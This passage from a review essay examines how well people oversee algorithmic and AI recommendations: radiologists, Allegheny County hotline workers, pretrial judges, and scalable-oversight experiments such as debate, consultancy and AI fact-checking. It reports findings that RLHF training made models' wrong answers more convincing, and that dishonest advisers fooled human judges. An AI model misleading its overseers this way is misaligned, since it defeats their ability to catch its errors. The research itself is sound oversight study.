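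Radiologists may also be more suspicious of AI than of colleagues. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists in Strasbourg reviewed first readings by either an AI or another radiologist. The odds that they would correct a wrong reading were about twice as high when it came from the AI, mainly because they rejected its false alarms. The Greek teachers, by contrast, corrected a harsh mark less fully when they thought it came from an AI. Across AI and human first readings, the radiologists corrected 193 of 394 false alarms (49%) but found only 20 of 52 missed cancers (38%).

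A reader can check an alarm by inspecting the spot the AI flagged, but a missed cancer could be anywhere in the images. Readers also get far more practice with false alarms. In Aberdeen, fewer than one in a hundred of the flags sent for further review led to a cancer diagnosis, so readers soon learn to doubt them. But they may go months without discovering that the AI has missed something. The students in the cockpit simulation had no such practice with false alarms, and they followed most of the aid's wrong instructions.

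Programmes can protect readers from the second problem by showing them the AI's result only after they have decided. The Aberdeen programme did this, so a reassuring result could not cut anyone's search short, but it increased the readers' workload by 6%. De Vries and colleagues report workload reductions of up to 31% for their main plan, based on a simulation in which the AI replaces the second reader whenever its result matches the first reader's decision not to recall a woman. Under that plan, nobody would look again for a cancer that the AI and the first reader had both missed.

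## Decisions on record: a child-welfare hotline and pretrial courts

Public officials also review computed recommendations, and their agencies record their decisions. Each decision had consequences for a family or a defendant. But unlike data from an experiment, these records don't include the correct answer for each case.

### A fault in Allegheny County's risk score

Workers at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, take calls about suspected abuse or neglect and decide whether to investigate, which they call screening a case in. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. Its two statistical models use county records to estimate, for each child, the chance that the authorities will remove the child from home and the chance of another call to the hotline. The tool converts each estimate to a score from 1 to 20 and displays the highest. A removal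 score of 18 or more makes the case a "mandatory screen-in", although a worker can still close it with a supervisor's approval.

Some displayed scores were wrong because a technical fault made database queries return zero for values that were not zero. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the inputs to find the score the tool should have displayed. Most scores were right or nearly right. The analysis covers 11,802 calls on which the workers had a choice.

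The workers often compensated for scores that were too low. They screened in almost 60% of cases whose displayed score was between 11 and 15 but should have been higher, compared with about 30% of other cases displayed in that range. Among cases that should have carried the mandatory label, they screened in about the same share whatever score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. The social workers who visited the families seem to have agreed with these decisions. More than half of the investigated cases with underestimated scores between 11 and 15 led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases in that range.

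They did less well with scores that were too high. They screened in 57% of the cases that carried the mandatory label by mistake and caught the other 43%. But they also rejected 34% of all mandatory labels, correct or not. If one label in five was a mistake, they rejected about 32% of the correct ones, not much less than 43%. They showed little sign of noticing overestimates below the top of the scale.

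### How close this comes to a test of oversight

This is close to a direct test of oversight. The errors were real, nobody told the workers to look for them, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to reject a mandatory label. Researchers could not ethically have deliberately shown workers false scores about real children.

However, the correct score is only what the model would have estimated, and the right decision about each family remains unknown. A worker might have a good reason, such as a recent investigation, to close a case with a correct high score.

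The fault's errors were also unusually easy to catch. Workers could see the correct family history in the county's data system. A query that wrongly returns zero causes an error only when the true value isn't zero, so the underestimates mostly concerned families with records that a worker could read. If the model had instead given the wrong weight to correct facts, workers would have had no such record to check. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well.

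A worker who ignored the score and just read the file would also appear to catch errors. The workers do seem to have used the score. Before the tool was introduced, they screened in 58% of the cases that would have received a mandatory label, and afterwards they screened in 71%. But this rise is hard to reconcile with their screening in such cases about equally often when the tool displayed a low score. The families affected by the fault may have differed from the rest.

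The workers apparently corrected individual cases without identifying the underlying fault. The tool showed them a score but not the inputs behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers who saw the inputs might have spotted the fault, or might have trusted the displayed figures and stopped checking the original data.

People sometimes follow wrong recommendations even when the stakes are high. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of sentencing recommendations in Maryland that contained human mistakes. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly harsh, but were more likely to follow mistakenly light ones for violent offences.

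### Who corrected whose bias

According to the summary in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), Cheng and colleagues (2022) found that the tool's decisions at the same hotline would have been racially biased, and that workers reduced the bias by overriding erroneous ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared decisions before and after the tool was introduced, and found only a slight fall in the screen-in rate for Black children and a slight rise for white children. The two findings are compatible, because workers' decisions can be less unequal than the tool's would have been and still be about as unequal as they were without it.

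A smaller racial gap may not reflect good judgement, because overriding at random also shrinks a gap. Suppose a tool would screen in 70% of Black children and 50% of white children. A worker who reversed a quarter of its decisions at random would screen in 60% and 50%, halving the gap without catching errors any better than chance. To credit the workers with oversight, researchers would need to know that the overridden decisions were wrong. They cannot fully establish that from county records, which may reflect heavier surveillance of some families, a criticism that *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* also discusses.

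Another child-protection tool seems to have helped correct workers' judgments. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment, found that giving workers access to the algorithm reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. The researchers suggest that a low score prompted workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype.

### Judges with and without a risk score

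Soon after an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant can go home on a promise to return to court or must first deposit money (cash bail). Many courts give judges the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses age and criminal history to score the risk that someone will miss court or be arrested again. Local rules turn the scores into a recommendation.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports the first randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)'s effect on judges. Court staff in Dane County, Wisconsin, calculated the PSA in every case but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even. The judge also had a police affidavit and sometimes heard from lawyers about the defendant's job and family.

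| | PSA hidden (943 cases) | PSA shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Released without cash bail | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Missed a court date | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| New criminal activity | 28.0% | 27.3% |

The PSA made almost no difference to these totals, though it may have changed individual decisions in both directions. The analysis covers a single judge, as *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) notes, so it is weak evidence about judges in general.

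*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer trial of 9,855 cases in four Utah counties, where judges decided from paper files without a hearing. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) analyses results from a third setting, a large mid-Atlantic city where the risk tool was different and every judge saw it. The table shows how often judges decided against the recommendation, including cases where they had not seen it.

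| | Against advice to release | Against stricter advice |
|---|---|---|
| Dane County, tool hidden | 15% | 57% |
| Dane County, tool shown | 11% | 48% |
| Utah, tool hidden | 80% | 15% |
| Utah, tool shown | 72% | 16% |
| Mid-Atlantic city, tool shown | 12% | 54% |

Most of this disagreement would have happened even if the judges had not seen the PSA's recommendation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Dane County judge departed from the PSA in 30% of all cases without seeing it and in about 25% after seeing it. In Utah the figures were about 58% and 52%. In both places, showing judges the recommendation raised their agreement with it by only about six percentage points.

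### Why an override rate is not a catch rate

Like the radiologists' rejection rates for the blood-clot tool, an override rate combines catches with false overrides. In the symbols of the first section, it is *pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*. If a tool errs in 15% of cases, a reviewer who catches 80% of its errors and never rejects a correct output has an override rate of 12%. A reviewer who rejects 12% of outputs at random has the same override rate but catches only 12% of the errors.

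Override rates are easy to collect, so researchers and agencies still use them to judge oversight. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) uses how often reviewers reject recommendations as one test of whether human review is nominal. But an override rate near zero is a warning sign only if the tool often errs.

Reviewers may also reject a recommendation because they disagree with the policy behind it. Data Collaborative for Justice's *Release Assessment Report* (2025) found that New York City's tool recommended release without bail for 79% of people charged with violent felonies between 2021 and 2023, while judges granted it to 25%. The tool bases its recommendations on how likely people are to attend court. A gap that large probably reflects judges' other concerns far more than errors in the predictions.

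### The outcomes nobody observes

Researchers can't turn override rates into catch rates without knowing which recommendations were wrong. When a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the mistake is on record, but nobody finds out whether a jailed defendant would have caused trouble. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

The raw rearrest rates from Utah can be misleading. When the tool was hidden and would have recommended release, 9.8% of the people whom judges released without cash bail were rearrested within two years, compared with 14.0% of those who had to post it. Judges may have spotted the riskier defendants, but the gap is an unreliable measure of the difference in risk because jail itself affects rearrest. Time in jail prevents some rearrests, so the real difference may have been larger. It may also have been smaller, because jail can make people lose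 their jobs and make later crime more likely.

A randomised trial solves part of the problem. Count it as an error if the judge releases someone who then misses court, or demands cash from someone who would have attended without it. Let *A* be the unknown share of all defendants who would attend if released. The share of defendants who faced unnecessary bail is then *A* minus the share whom the judge released and who did attend. So

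error rate = (released and missed court) + *A* − (released and attended).

Random assignment makes *A* the same in both groups, on average, so it cancels when researchers subtract one group's error rate from the other's. In the 2020 data from Dane County, the error rate is 23.1% + *A* − 51.6% without the PSA and 23.3% + *A* − 51.1% with it. The judge's error rate was therefore about 0.8 percentage points higher with the PSA, a difference well within chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues, using slightly updated data, also found no significant change in accuracy. But by a rough calculation from these counts, the margin of error is about seven points either way, so the trial could have missed a useful improvement or a harmful decline.

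They also found that following the PSA in every case would have produced more errors than the judge made, largely by imposing cash bail on people who did not need it. This is encouraging for human oversight, but the result partly reflects where the county set the line between release and bail. The same scores might have done better with a more lenient line.

### Nine judges in ten

Angelova and colleagues removed that complication by comparing each judge with the tool at the same release rate. For example, they compared a judge who released 80% of defendants with a policy of releasing the 80% with the lowest risk scores. To estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, they used the near-random assignment of cases to judges. Some judges release many more people than others, and the trend in misconduct from stricter to more lenient judges indicates what would happen if everyone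 went free. Without this estimate, the share of judges doing worse than the tool could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on what one assumes about the people in jail.

With it, an estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the tool when they overrode it. On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Almost 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. The 10% who did better than the tool also reduced racial disparities between defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

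The better judges had no more experience than the rest, but fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. They seem to have made better use of information that the tool lacked. In a survey described in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), they put more weight on factors such as drug use and ability to pay, and less on demographics. Unlike the better judges, the weaker ones became stricter after hearing a case in which an unrelated defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

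An average over all judges would have hidden this group, and an experiment with one judge could have picked someone inside or outside it. The estimate depends on extrapolating from lenient judges and on assuming that judges are trying only to prevent misconduct. The law in that city requires them to do so, and the researchers found similar results for different types of misconduct, but a judge may still care about things the law excludes.

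### Higher stakes and more deference

Like the reviewers described earlier, judges are blamed mostly for lenient mistakes, because only those become visible. Kentucky judges were already told whether a defendant was at low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011 a new law spread the blame beyond the judge by also recommending no cash bail for anyone at low or moderate risk, which covered about 90% of cases. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

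*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) separated the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the score. A defendant with 13 points was moderate risk and got the recommendation, while one with 14 points was high risk and did not. An earlier version of the paper (Albright, 2024) reports that crossing this line changed the chance of release without cash bail by 6.1 percentage points before the law and 13.7 percentage points after it. After allowing for judges who had previously ignored the risk levels, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common in these borderline cases.

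Albright argues that a judge who follows the recommendation can pass some of the blame for a bad outcome to the legislature. The results fit this explanation, but Albright did not measure blame, and some judges may have been respecting the legislature's wishes. Either way, the judges acted differently on the same prediction, so automation bias, in the sense of excessive faith in a machine, cannot fully explain their decisions.

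Elections raise the stakes for judges more directly. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied bail judges in competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, judges seeking another term became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed. This is a rare test of higher stakes on real officials, and it suggests that public scrutiny made judges defer more but did not make their decisions more accurate. The result fits the earlier formula for unequal penalties, because just before an election a judge risks far more by releasing someone against the tool's advice than by detaining someone in line with it. The study does not show what a judge would do if only the stakes for the defendant rose.

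### What online experiments would have predicted

Green and Chen's online participants did worse with a risk score than the score did alone, and so did most judges in the mid-Atlantic city. The low-stakes result held for most of these judges even though they had experience, more information and real responsibility. The Dane County judge and the Allegheny workers did better than one would expect from those experiments, and both had useful information that their tools lacked or had got wrong.

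The experiments were a poorer guide to how far officials defer. Participants' choices nearly matched the AI's bias in the hiring study by Wilson and colleagues, but judges in Wisconsin and Utah moved only slightly towards the PSA. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), which reviews field studies, also finds that professional judgement often mutes an algorithm's effect. One exception is *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019), which found that risk scores led judges to give longer sentences to higher-scoring defendants and shorter ones to lower-scoring defendants.

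Deference can also fade too slowly for a short experiment to detect. Megan Stevenson's 2018 study of Kentucky, which The Intercept (2020) describes, found that releases without bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law took effect. By the start of 2016, more than half of that increase had disappeared. Albright's 2024 version found that judges who served more Black defendants followed the lenient recommendation less often, which widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical scores. Outside Kentucky, *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024) found smaller racial disparities among judges who followed the tool more often, with no difference in reoffending.

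So online experiments probably overstate automation bias among officials like these, but the officials' oversight is not necessarily better than the experiments suggest, because a judge who resists a tool and overrides it badly is no safer than one who accepts everything. The tools may also explain some of the resistance. Each gave officials a number or a brief recommendation, usually about a type of case they had long handled without help. A system that reads the whole file and writes a reasoned report leaves the reviewer with less independent evidence, and may be much harder to resist.

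## Human judges of stronger AI systems: debate, consultation and fact-checking

Judges and hotline workers reviewed a score or a short recommendation about cases they already knew how to decide. AI developers have a harder problem, because they need people to judge work that those people could not have done themselves. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to make this possible, usually by having AI help the people judging.

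Developers need such judgments mainly for training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like those rated highly. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out that if the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, this trains a model to sound truthful but not necessarily to be truthful.

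Human studies of scalable oversight are a kind of reliance experiment. Researchers pay people to answer questions whose right answers are known, give them advice from an AI that may mislead them, and count how often they answer correctly. The judges have little at stake, but this is fairly realistic, because the people who rate answers for AI developers are often paid workers too, and a wrong rating has little consequence for them. An experiment with paid raters is therefore closer to the real work than an experiment that uses crowd workers to study courtroom decisions. The main difference is that real ratings can shape a model that millions of people use.

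### Sandwiching

To find out whether a judge was right, researchers need someone who knows more than the judge. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed a method for this called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task at which the AI is better than ordinary people but worse than experts. Ordinary people try to get reliable answers from the AI without expert help, and experts check the results afterwards. The ordinary people stand in for humanity at a future time when no expert knows more than the AI.

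In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simple version at the AI company Anthropic, using published answer keys instead of experts. Participants could question a chatbot as much as they liked while answering multiple-choice questions. Some questions came from specialist exams, and others were about a story of about 5,000 words that participants had only five minutes to consult.

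| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| AI alone, using the best method tested | 66% | 67% |
| People with the AI | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 93.5% |

People and AI together beat either alone, but these figures come from only four people per task. The researchers hired five for each task and excluded the top scorer on each, who got 84% on the exam questions or 89% on the story questions without help. They reasoned that someone who outperforms the AI is not a non-expert, but they acknowledge that the exclusion makes it harder to see cases where the AI does not help. Participants earned at least $20 an hour and nothing extra for right answers. They also learned the right answer after every question, which nobody could tell them if the AI knew more than any expert.

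High confidence was not a reliable sign that an answer was right. When the four participants' combined vote on an exam question reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) later reanalysed the conversations from this experiment. On the exam questions, participants who ended up right had sent the chatbot an average of 4.5 messages, and those who ended up wrong had sent 5.6. Recchia and colleagues suspect that participants often answered what they already knew and accepted the AI's word on the rest. That would raise the score without anyone detecting an error, and the advantage would shrink as AI systems came to know everything the participants knew. The evidence is only suggestive, because people may also talk longer about harder questions. The researchers found no such pattern on the story questions,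 where participants could check the chatbot's claims by asking for a quotation and looking it up in the text.

### Two opponents or one adviser

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a more elaborate method, debate, in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a judge picks one. The method depends on lying being harder than exposing a lie, so that the debater with the right answer tends to win. Researchers usually compare debate with consultation (which they call "consultancy"), in which one adviser argues for a single answer and the judge asks questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that consultation has the same structure as an ordinary person deciding whether to accept one model's answer.

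In the first experiments, in 2022, Parrish and colleagues tested one-turn and two-turn debates on hard reading questions, with judges who had limited time to look at the text. Neither kind helped the judges, although the researchers paid them for the quality of their answers.

Michael and colleagues then hid the text from the judges completely. Each judge answered a question about a science-fiction story they had never read, relying on arguments from advisers who had the whole story and on short quotations that the software confirmed were genuine. Nineteen people took turns as advisers and judges. Most were members of New York University's debating team, and six belonged to the research team. The university paid them by the hour whatever their score, but the researchers ranked them on a leaderboard.

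Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultation. They also received a leaderboard score, which penalized confident mistakes. A judge who gave the right answer a probability *p* scored log₂ *p*, minus 0.05 for each extra round. Before the deduction for rounds, that is about −0.15 for a probability of 90%, −1 for 50% and −3.3 for 10%. The average score was −0.89 after debates and −1.24 after consultations. A judge who answered 50% at the start and stopped would have scored −1, which is better than the average after consultations.

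Michael and colleagues also identified why judges went wrong in about 25 debates and 25 consultations. In 38% of the failed debates, the judge had overlooked a clear argument from the honest side, and in 25% the judge had stopped after one round. More effort could prevent both mistakes, and the researchers suggest that a stronger reward for being right might stop judges from finishing too early. In 52% of the failed consultations, the judge could not get the deciding evidence out of a dishonest adviser. Higher stakes would help less with that problem, so an experiment with no money at stake may understate debate's advantage over consultation.

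When GPT-4 took the advisers' place, the advantage disappeared, partly because GPT-4 was bad at lying. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues found the advantage again with a newer model, GPT-4-Turbo, by generating 16 versions of each argument and using the most persuasive. The judges again could not see the story. The researchers hired 30 annotators through a platform and, after a test phase, kept 21 who explained their decisions well and tended to agree with the others. These judges were probably better than most people who review AI output. Without any advice, people got 60% of the questions right.

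Two newer studies used facts about the world instead of hidden stories. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), 507 people from Prolific judged statements about little-known science and technology, such as the history of supersonic airliners. About half of the participants began with a false belief about the topic.

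| Study | Adviser | Right after consultation | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 78% | 88% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | AI | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% | 58% |

The gap of about ten points is fairly consistent, but debate did not make the judges reliable in the newest study. Their 58% accuracy on two-way choices is hard to distinguish from guessing with roughly a hundred judges in each group. The debate group also had more wrong beliefs to correct, since it started at 41% accuracy and the consultation group at 51%. Combining several judges' votes and giving confident judges more weight raised accuracy to 65%. Letting judges discuss the question after the debate did not improve accuracy.

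### An adviser who is wrong half the time

In all these experiments, the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. This makes the comparison with debate fair in one sense, because the judge starts with even odds in both. But it also favours debate, because a judge who trusts a consultant that is wrong so often does badly, and few people would consult such an adviser.

The results from Michael and colleagues allow a rough calculation of how much this matters. Dishonest human advisers fooled the judges 40% of the time, so the catch rate was 60%. Since judges were right in 74% of all consultations, they must have been right about 88% of the time when the adviser was honest, which means a false override rate of about 12%. If those rates stayed the same for an adviser who was wrong less often, judges would be right this often:

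| Adviser wrong | Judge always accepts the advice | Consultation | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 74% | 84% |
| 25% | 75% | 81% | 84% |
| 10% | 90% | 85% | 84% |
| 5% | 95% | 87% | 84% |

Debate is no longer more accurate than consultation when the adviser is wrong in fewer than about one case in seven. Accepting every answer the adviser gives is more accurate than debate when the adviser is wrong less than 16% of the time. The true figures would differ, because judges would trust a better adviser more and a good adviser's rare mistakes would probably be on the hardest questions.

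The choice between debate and consultation also depends on which errors do more harm. If 50 of 1,000 answers were wrong, judges would miss 20 of them after consultations and 8 after debates. They would also reject about 114 right answers after consultations and 152 after debates. Debate could be the better choice, despite its lower overall accuracy, if a missed error would be disastrous and a wrongly rejected answer would only waste time.

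Michael and colleagues defend their design as a worst case. They do not expect real AI to be wrong half the time, but they worry that training on human approval could produce advisers that are persuasive when wrong. Wen and colleagues found evidence of this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They gave people a few minutes to judge a model's answers to story questions and programming problems, before and after this kind of training. The training made the answers more convincing but not more often correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the story questions and 18 on the programming problems.

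That result is a good reason to test judges against persuasive errors. It also means a catch rate can become outdated when a developer retrains the model, even if the reviewers and the task stay the same. But it doesn't justify making the adviser wrong half the time, because people who expect constant lies behave differently from people who expect an occasional mistake. When GPT-4 was the consultant, for example, judges caught 87% of its wrong answers but also rejected 26% of its right ones.

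### An adviser who is usually right

Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments in which the AI was right 75% of the time and participants knew it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". Each question had two possible answers and concerned contract law, the law of evidence, medicine or Lojban, an invented language.

In the first experiment, 192 people from Prolific questioned a GPT-3.5 chatbot, taking a median of about seven minutes per question. They answered correctly 71% of the time. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had accepted the answer the model gave when the researchers asked it directly. Half of the participants also saw arguments for both answers, as in a very short debate. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, although they did better on the questions the AI got wrong.

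Each participant faced exactly one question that the AI had answered wrong, and 72 of the 192 (37.5%) got that question right. Overall accuracy was 71%, which means participants also rejected about 18% of the AI's correct answers. At those rates, human review improves accuracy only if the AI errs more than about 32% of the time, and this AI erred 25% of the time.

Participants detected errors even less often than the 37.5% figure suggests. Recchia and colleagues read all 72 conversations and found that in 20 of them the chatbot had given the right answer this time. In a few others, the participant had clicked the wrong button or succeeded by luck. In 40 cases, or 21% of the 192, the participant had drawn out a contradiction or pieced the answer together from what the chatbot said. The researchers warn that looking for contradictions would not work against a model that is consistently wrong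 or lies competently.

For the second experiment, they hired 106 freelancers who had done well on a trial task. Over several weeks, each freelancer answered 48 questions, seeing GPT-4's answer to each one and then researching it online for about 20 minutes. Half also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. Those with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggested points were likely to help.

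The freelancers in this experiment could earn unusually large sums for this kind of research. All of them earned $17.50 per question, and the last 39 could also earn $15 for each right answer, up to $675. The accuracy of those 39 was 75% with the list and 74% without it, no clear improvement on the earlier freelancers' 72% and 74%. The researchers also changed the instructions for the last 39, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bonus. The new instructions allowed people to research for longer than 20 minutes, but few did.

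The research also made people more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong and even when they had money at stake. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, people's tendency to look for and favour evidence for what they already believe. Someone who has seen the AI's answer may find a source that confirms one of its minor claims and take this as support for its conclusion. If so, a conscientious reviewer with more time could become more certain of a mistake. Another ten freelancers who never saw the AI's answer were right 73% of the time, and the best two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106. This suggests that seeing the answer first may hold back the best reviewers, though the group was too small to show that people do better without AI.

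Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges and a leading model in which any scalable oversight method had beaten simple consultation with an AI that argues for the answer it thinks is right. The 2026 study by Carro and colleagues does not fill that gap, because its consultant argued for each answer equally often, not just for the one it thought was right. Other recent work, such as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), tests debate mainly as a way to score answers for training rather than to help people.

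### Checking facts for Google

*Human-AI Complementarity* comes closer to real oversight work. Researchers at Google DeepMind took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Trained raters established which sentences were accurate. The researchers also built an AI fact-checker that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations and gives a verdict.

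The AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. People from Prolific who could search the web judged 75.1% correctly, and the majority verdict of several people was correct for 80.6%.

The AI was much less accurate when it was unsure. The researchers measured its confidence by running it 50 times on each sentence and counting how often the usable runs agreed. On the 280 sentences where agreement was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, and the human raters' majority verdict was right 71.3%. Letting people decide those sentences and the AI decide the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

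The researchers then tested nine kinds of AI assistance for the people who checked the uncertain sentences. The table compares two of them with no assistance. (The figure of 45% is a calculation from the overall accuracy.)

| What the rater saw from the AI | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71% | 61% | 67% |
| Search results and quotations | 79% | 64% | 73% |
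| The same, plus its reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 70% |

Seeing the AI's verdict made people more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The quotations alone helped only about half as much when the AI was right, but they did not make people less accurate when it was wrong, presumably because people still had to reach their own conclusion. The researchers also tried a one-round debate, in which people saw two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts. Accuracy was 65%, the lowest of any group, though not significantly lower than with no help. Unlike the judges in the story experiments, these raters could look things up, and the researchers suspect that many ignored the outputs because they were so long.

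In a further experiment, more people used the quotations to check the uncertain sentences. Their majority verdicts were right 84.5% of the time, which raised overall accuracy to 91.3%.

That improvement on the AI alone came entirely from the sentences on which the AI was unsure. The AI made about 236 errors, of which about 111 were in the 280 uncertain sentences. The best arrangement cut those 111 errors to about 43. The other 125 were in sentences the AI was more confident about. Nobody checked those sentences, and they accounted for about three quarters of the errors that remained.

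### A bonus and some practice

The DeepMind researchers also tested whether money would make people better at catching the AI's errors. They offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they completed at least six ratings and got at least 80% of them right. They made this offer to raters with no AI help, raters who saw only the quotations and search results, and raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict.

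The bonus did not significantly improve overall accuracy in any of these groups. Raters without AI help were 68.9% accurate with the bonus and 67.3% without it. Those who saw the quotations were 72.4% accurate with the bonus and 73.3% without it, and those who saw the verdict also did slightly worse with the bonus. These results make a large benefit unlikely. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the margins of error allow for a gain of up to about eight percentage points among raters without help and four or five among the others.

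The bonus did not significantly reduce overreliance either. On the sentences that the AI had got wrong, raters without help scored 67% with the bonus and 61% without it, a barely statistically significant difference. These raters had not seen the AI's verdict, so they had improved at judging hard sentences, not at resisting bad advice. Raters who saw the verdict scored only about 40% on the same sentences, even with the bonus. Higher pay did reduce overreliance in the maze experiment, perhaps because extra effort exposes a wrong route more reliably than a false claim about history or chemistry.

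The bonus made the raters slower, which suggests they tried harder. But the target may have weakened their motivation. Someone who is right 70% of the time has a 42% chance of reaching 80% after six ratings but only an 11% chance after 36, about the number participants typically completed in these experiments. An average rater who kept working therefore had little chance of earning the bonus. The researchers also ran the bonus groups with AI help a week after the comparison groups. The result is good evidence that this bonus did not work, but weaker evidence that no reward would work.

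Practice made a much bigger difference. In a third round, with raters drawn from the same pool, accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, though some of this may be because the better raters were more likely to come back. The quotations no longer made a significant difference to these raters. On the uncertain sentences, showing them everything, including the AI's verdict and its confidence, reduced accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%.

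This also casts some doubt on the figure of 91.3%. The researchers had invited everyone from the earlier experiments to help produce it, so the raters who did had more practice than the unassisted raters who produced the 89.3%. In the third round, when both groups had practised, the arrangement was right 90.3% of the time without help and 90.5% with the quotations. Much of the apparent benefit of the quotations may therefore have come from the raters' experience.

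The practice effect is partly encouraging for oversight at work, because it suggests that short experiments understate how good reviewers can become. But an employer who chose a tool because it helped beginners could end up with one that makes experienced staff perform worse.

### When people and AI do better together

The DeepMind results fit the broader evidence on teams of people and AI. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), whose review is mentioned in the section on oversight laws, combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, the teams did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Recchia and colleagues summarize the review as showing that teams lost accuracy when making decisions but did better when creating content. The experiments from 2022 and 2023 alone show no average loss, so the overall loss may not apply to newer systems.

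The review also found that teamwork helped where people were better than the AI and hurt where they were worse. Google's fact-checkers faced both situations. The AI was better on the full set of 1,918 sentences, and the fact-checkers could not match it even with help, but they were better on the 280 uncertain sentences, where their work improved the result.

Sending people only the cases they are better at therefore looks sound, but it requires knowing which cases those are. The DeepMind researchers used the AI's confidence to choose them, which worked because its confidence matched its accuracy fairly well. An AI that was often confident and wrong would send people the wrong cases. The researchers also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure the benefit, so the gain would probably be slightly smaller on new sentences.

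### Comparing methods and certifying a safeguard

Most researchers in this field do not claim that their experiments prove a safeguard works. Bowman and colleagues write that their results are too weak to validate their method for high-stakes use, and Michael and colleagues call their reading task a proxy for the real problem. The case for such experiments is that they compare methods. If artificial conditions lower accuracy equally under debate and consultation, researchers can still learn which method is better, even though neither accuracy figure would hold under other conditions.

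This is a reasonable defence, but the conditions often change which method works better. Debate beat consultation when the advisers were human, but not when the adviser was GPT-4. It helped judges who could not see the text, but not Google's raters, who could search the web. Quotations helped beginners but not experienced raters. By the calculation above, a lower AI error rate could also reverse the ranking of debate and consultation. A developer choosing between methods would need a comparison that matches its own raters, the information available to them and its AI's error rate. Researchers could at least run each comparison at several error rates, which would cost little more than running it at one.

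Failures in these experiments may be more informative than successes. If people with 20 minutes, internet access and $15 at stake cannot improve on an AI that is wrong a quarter of the time, there is little reason to expect them to improve on a better AI whose errors are harder to find. Failures caused by carelessness are an exception, because higher stakes might make people more careful.

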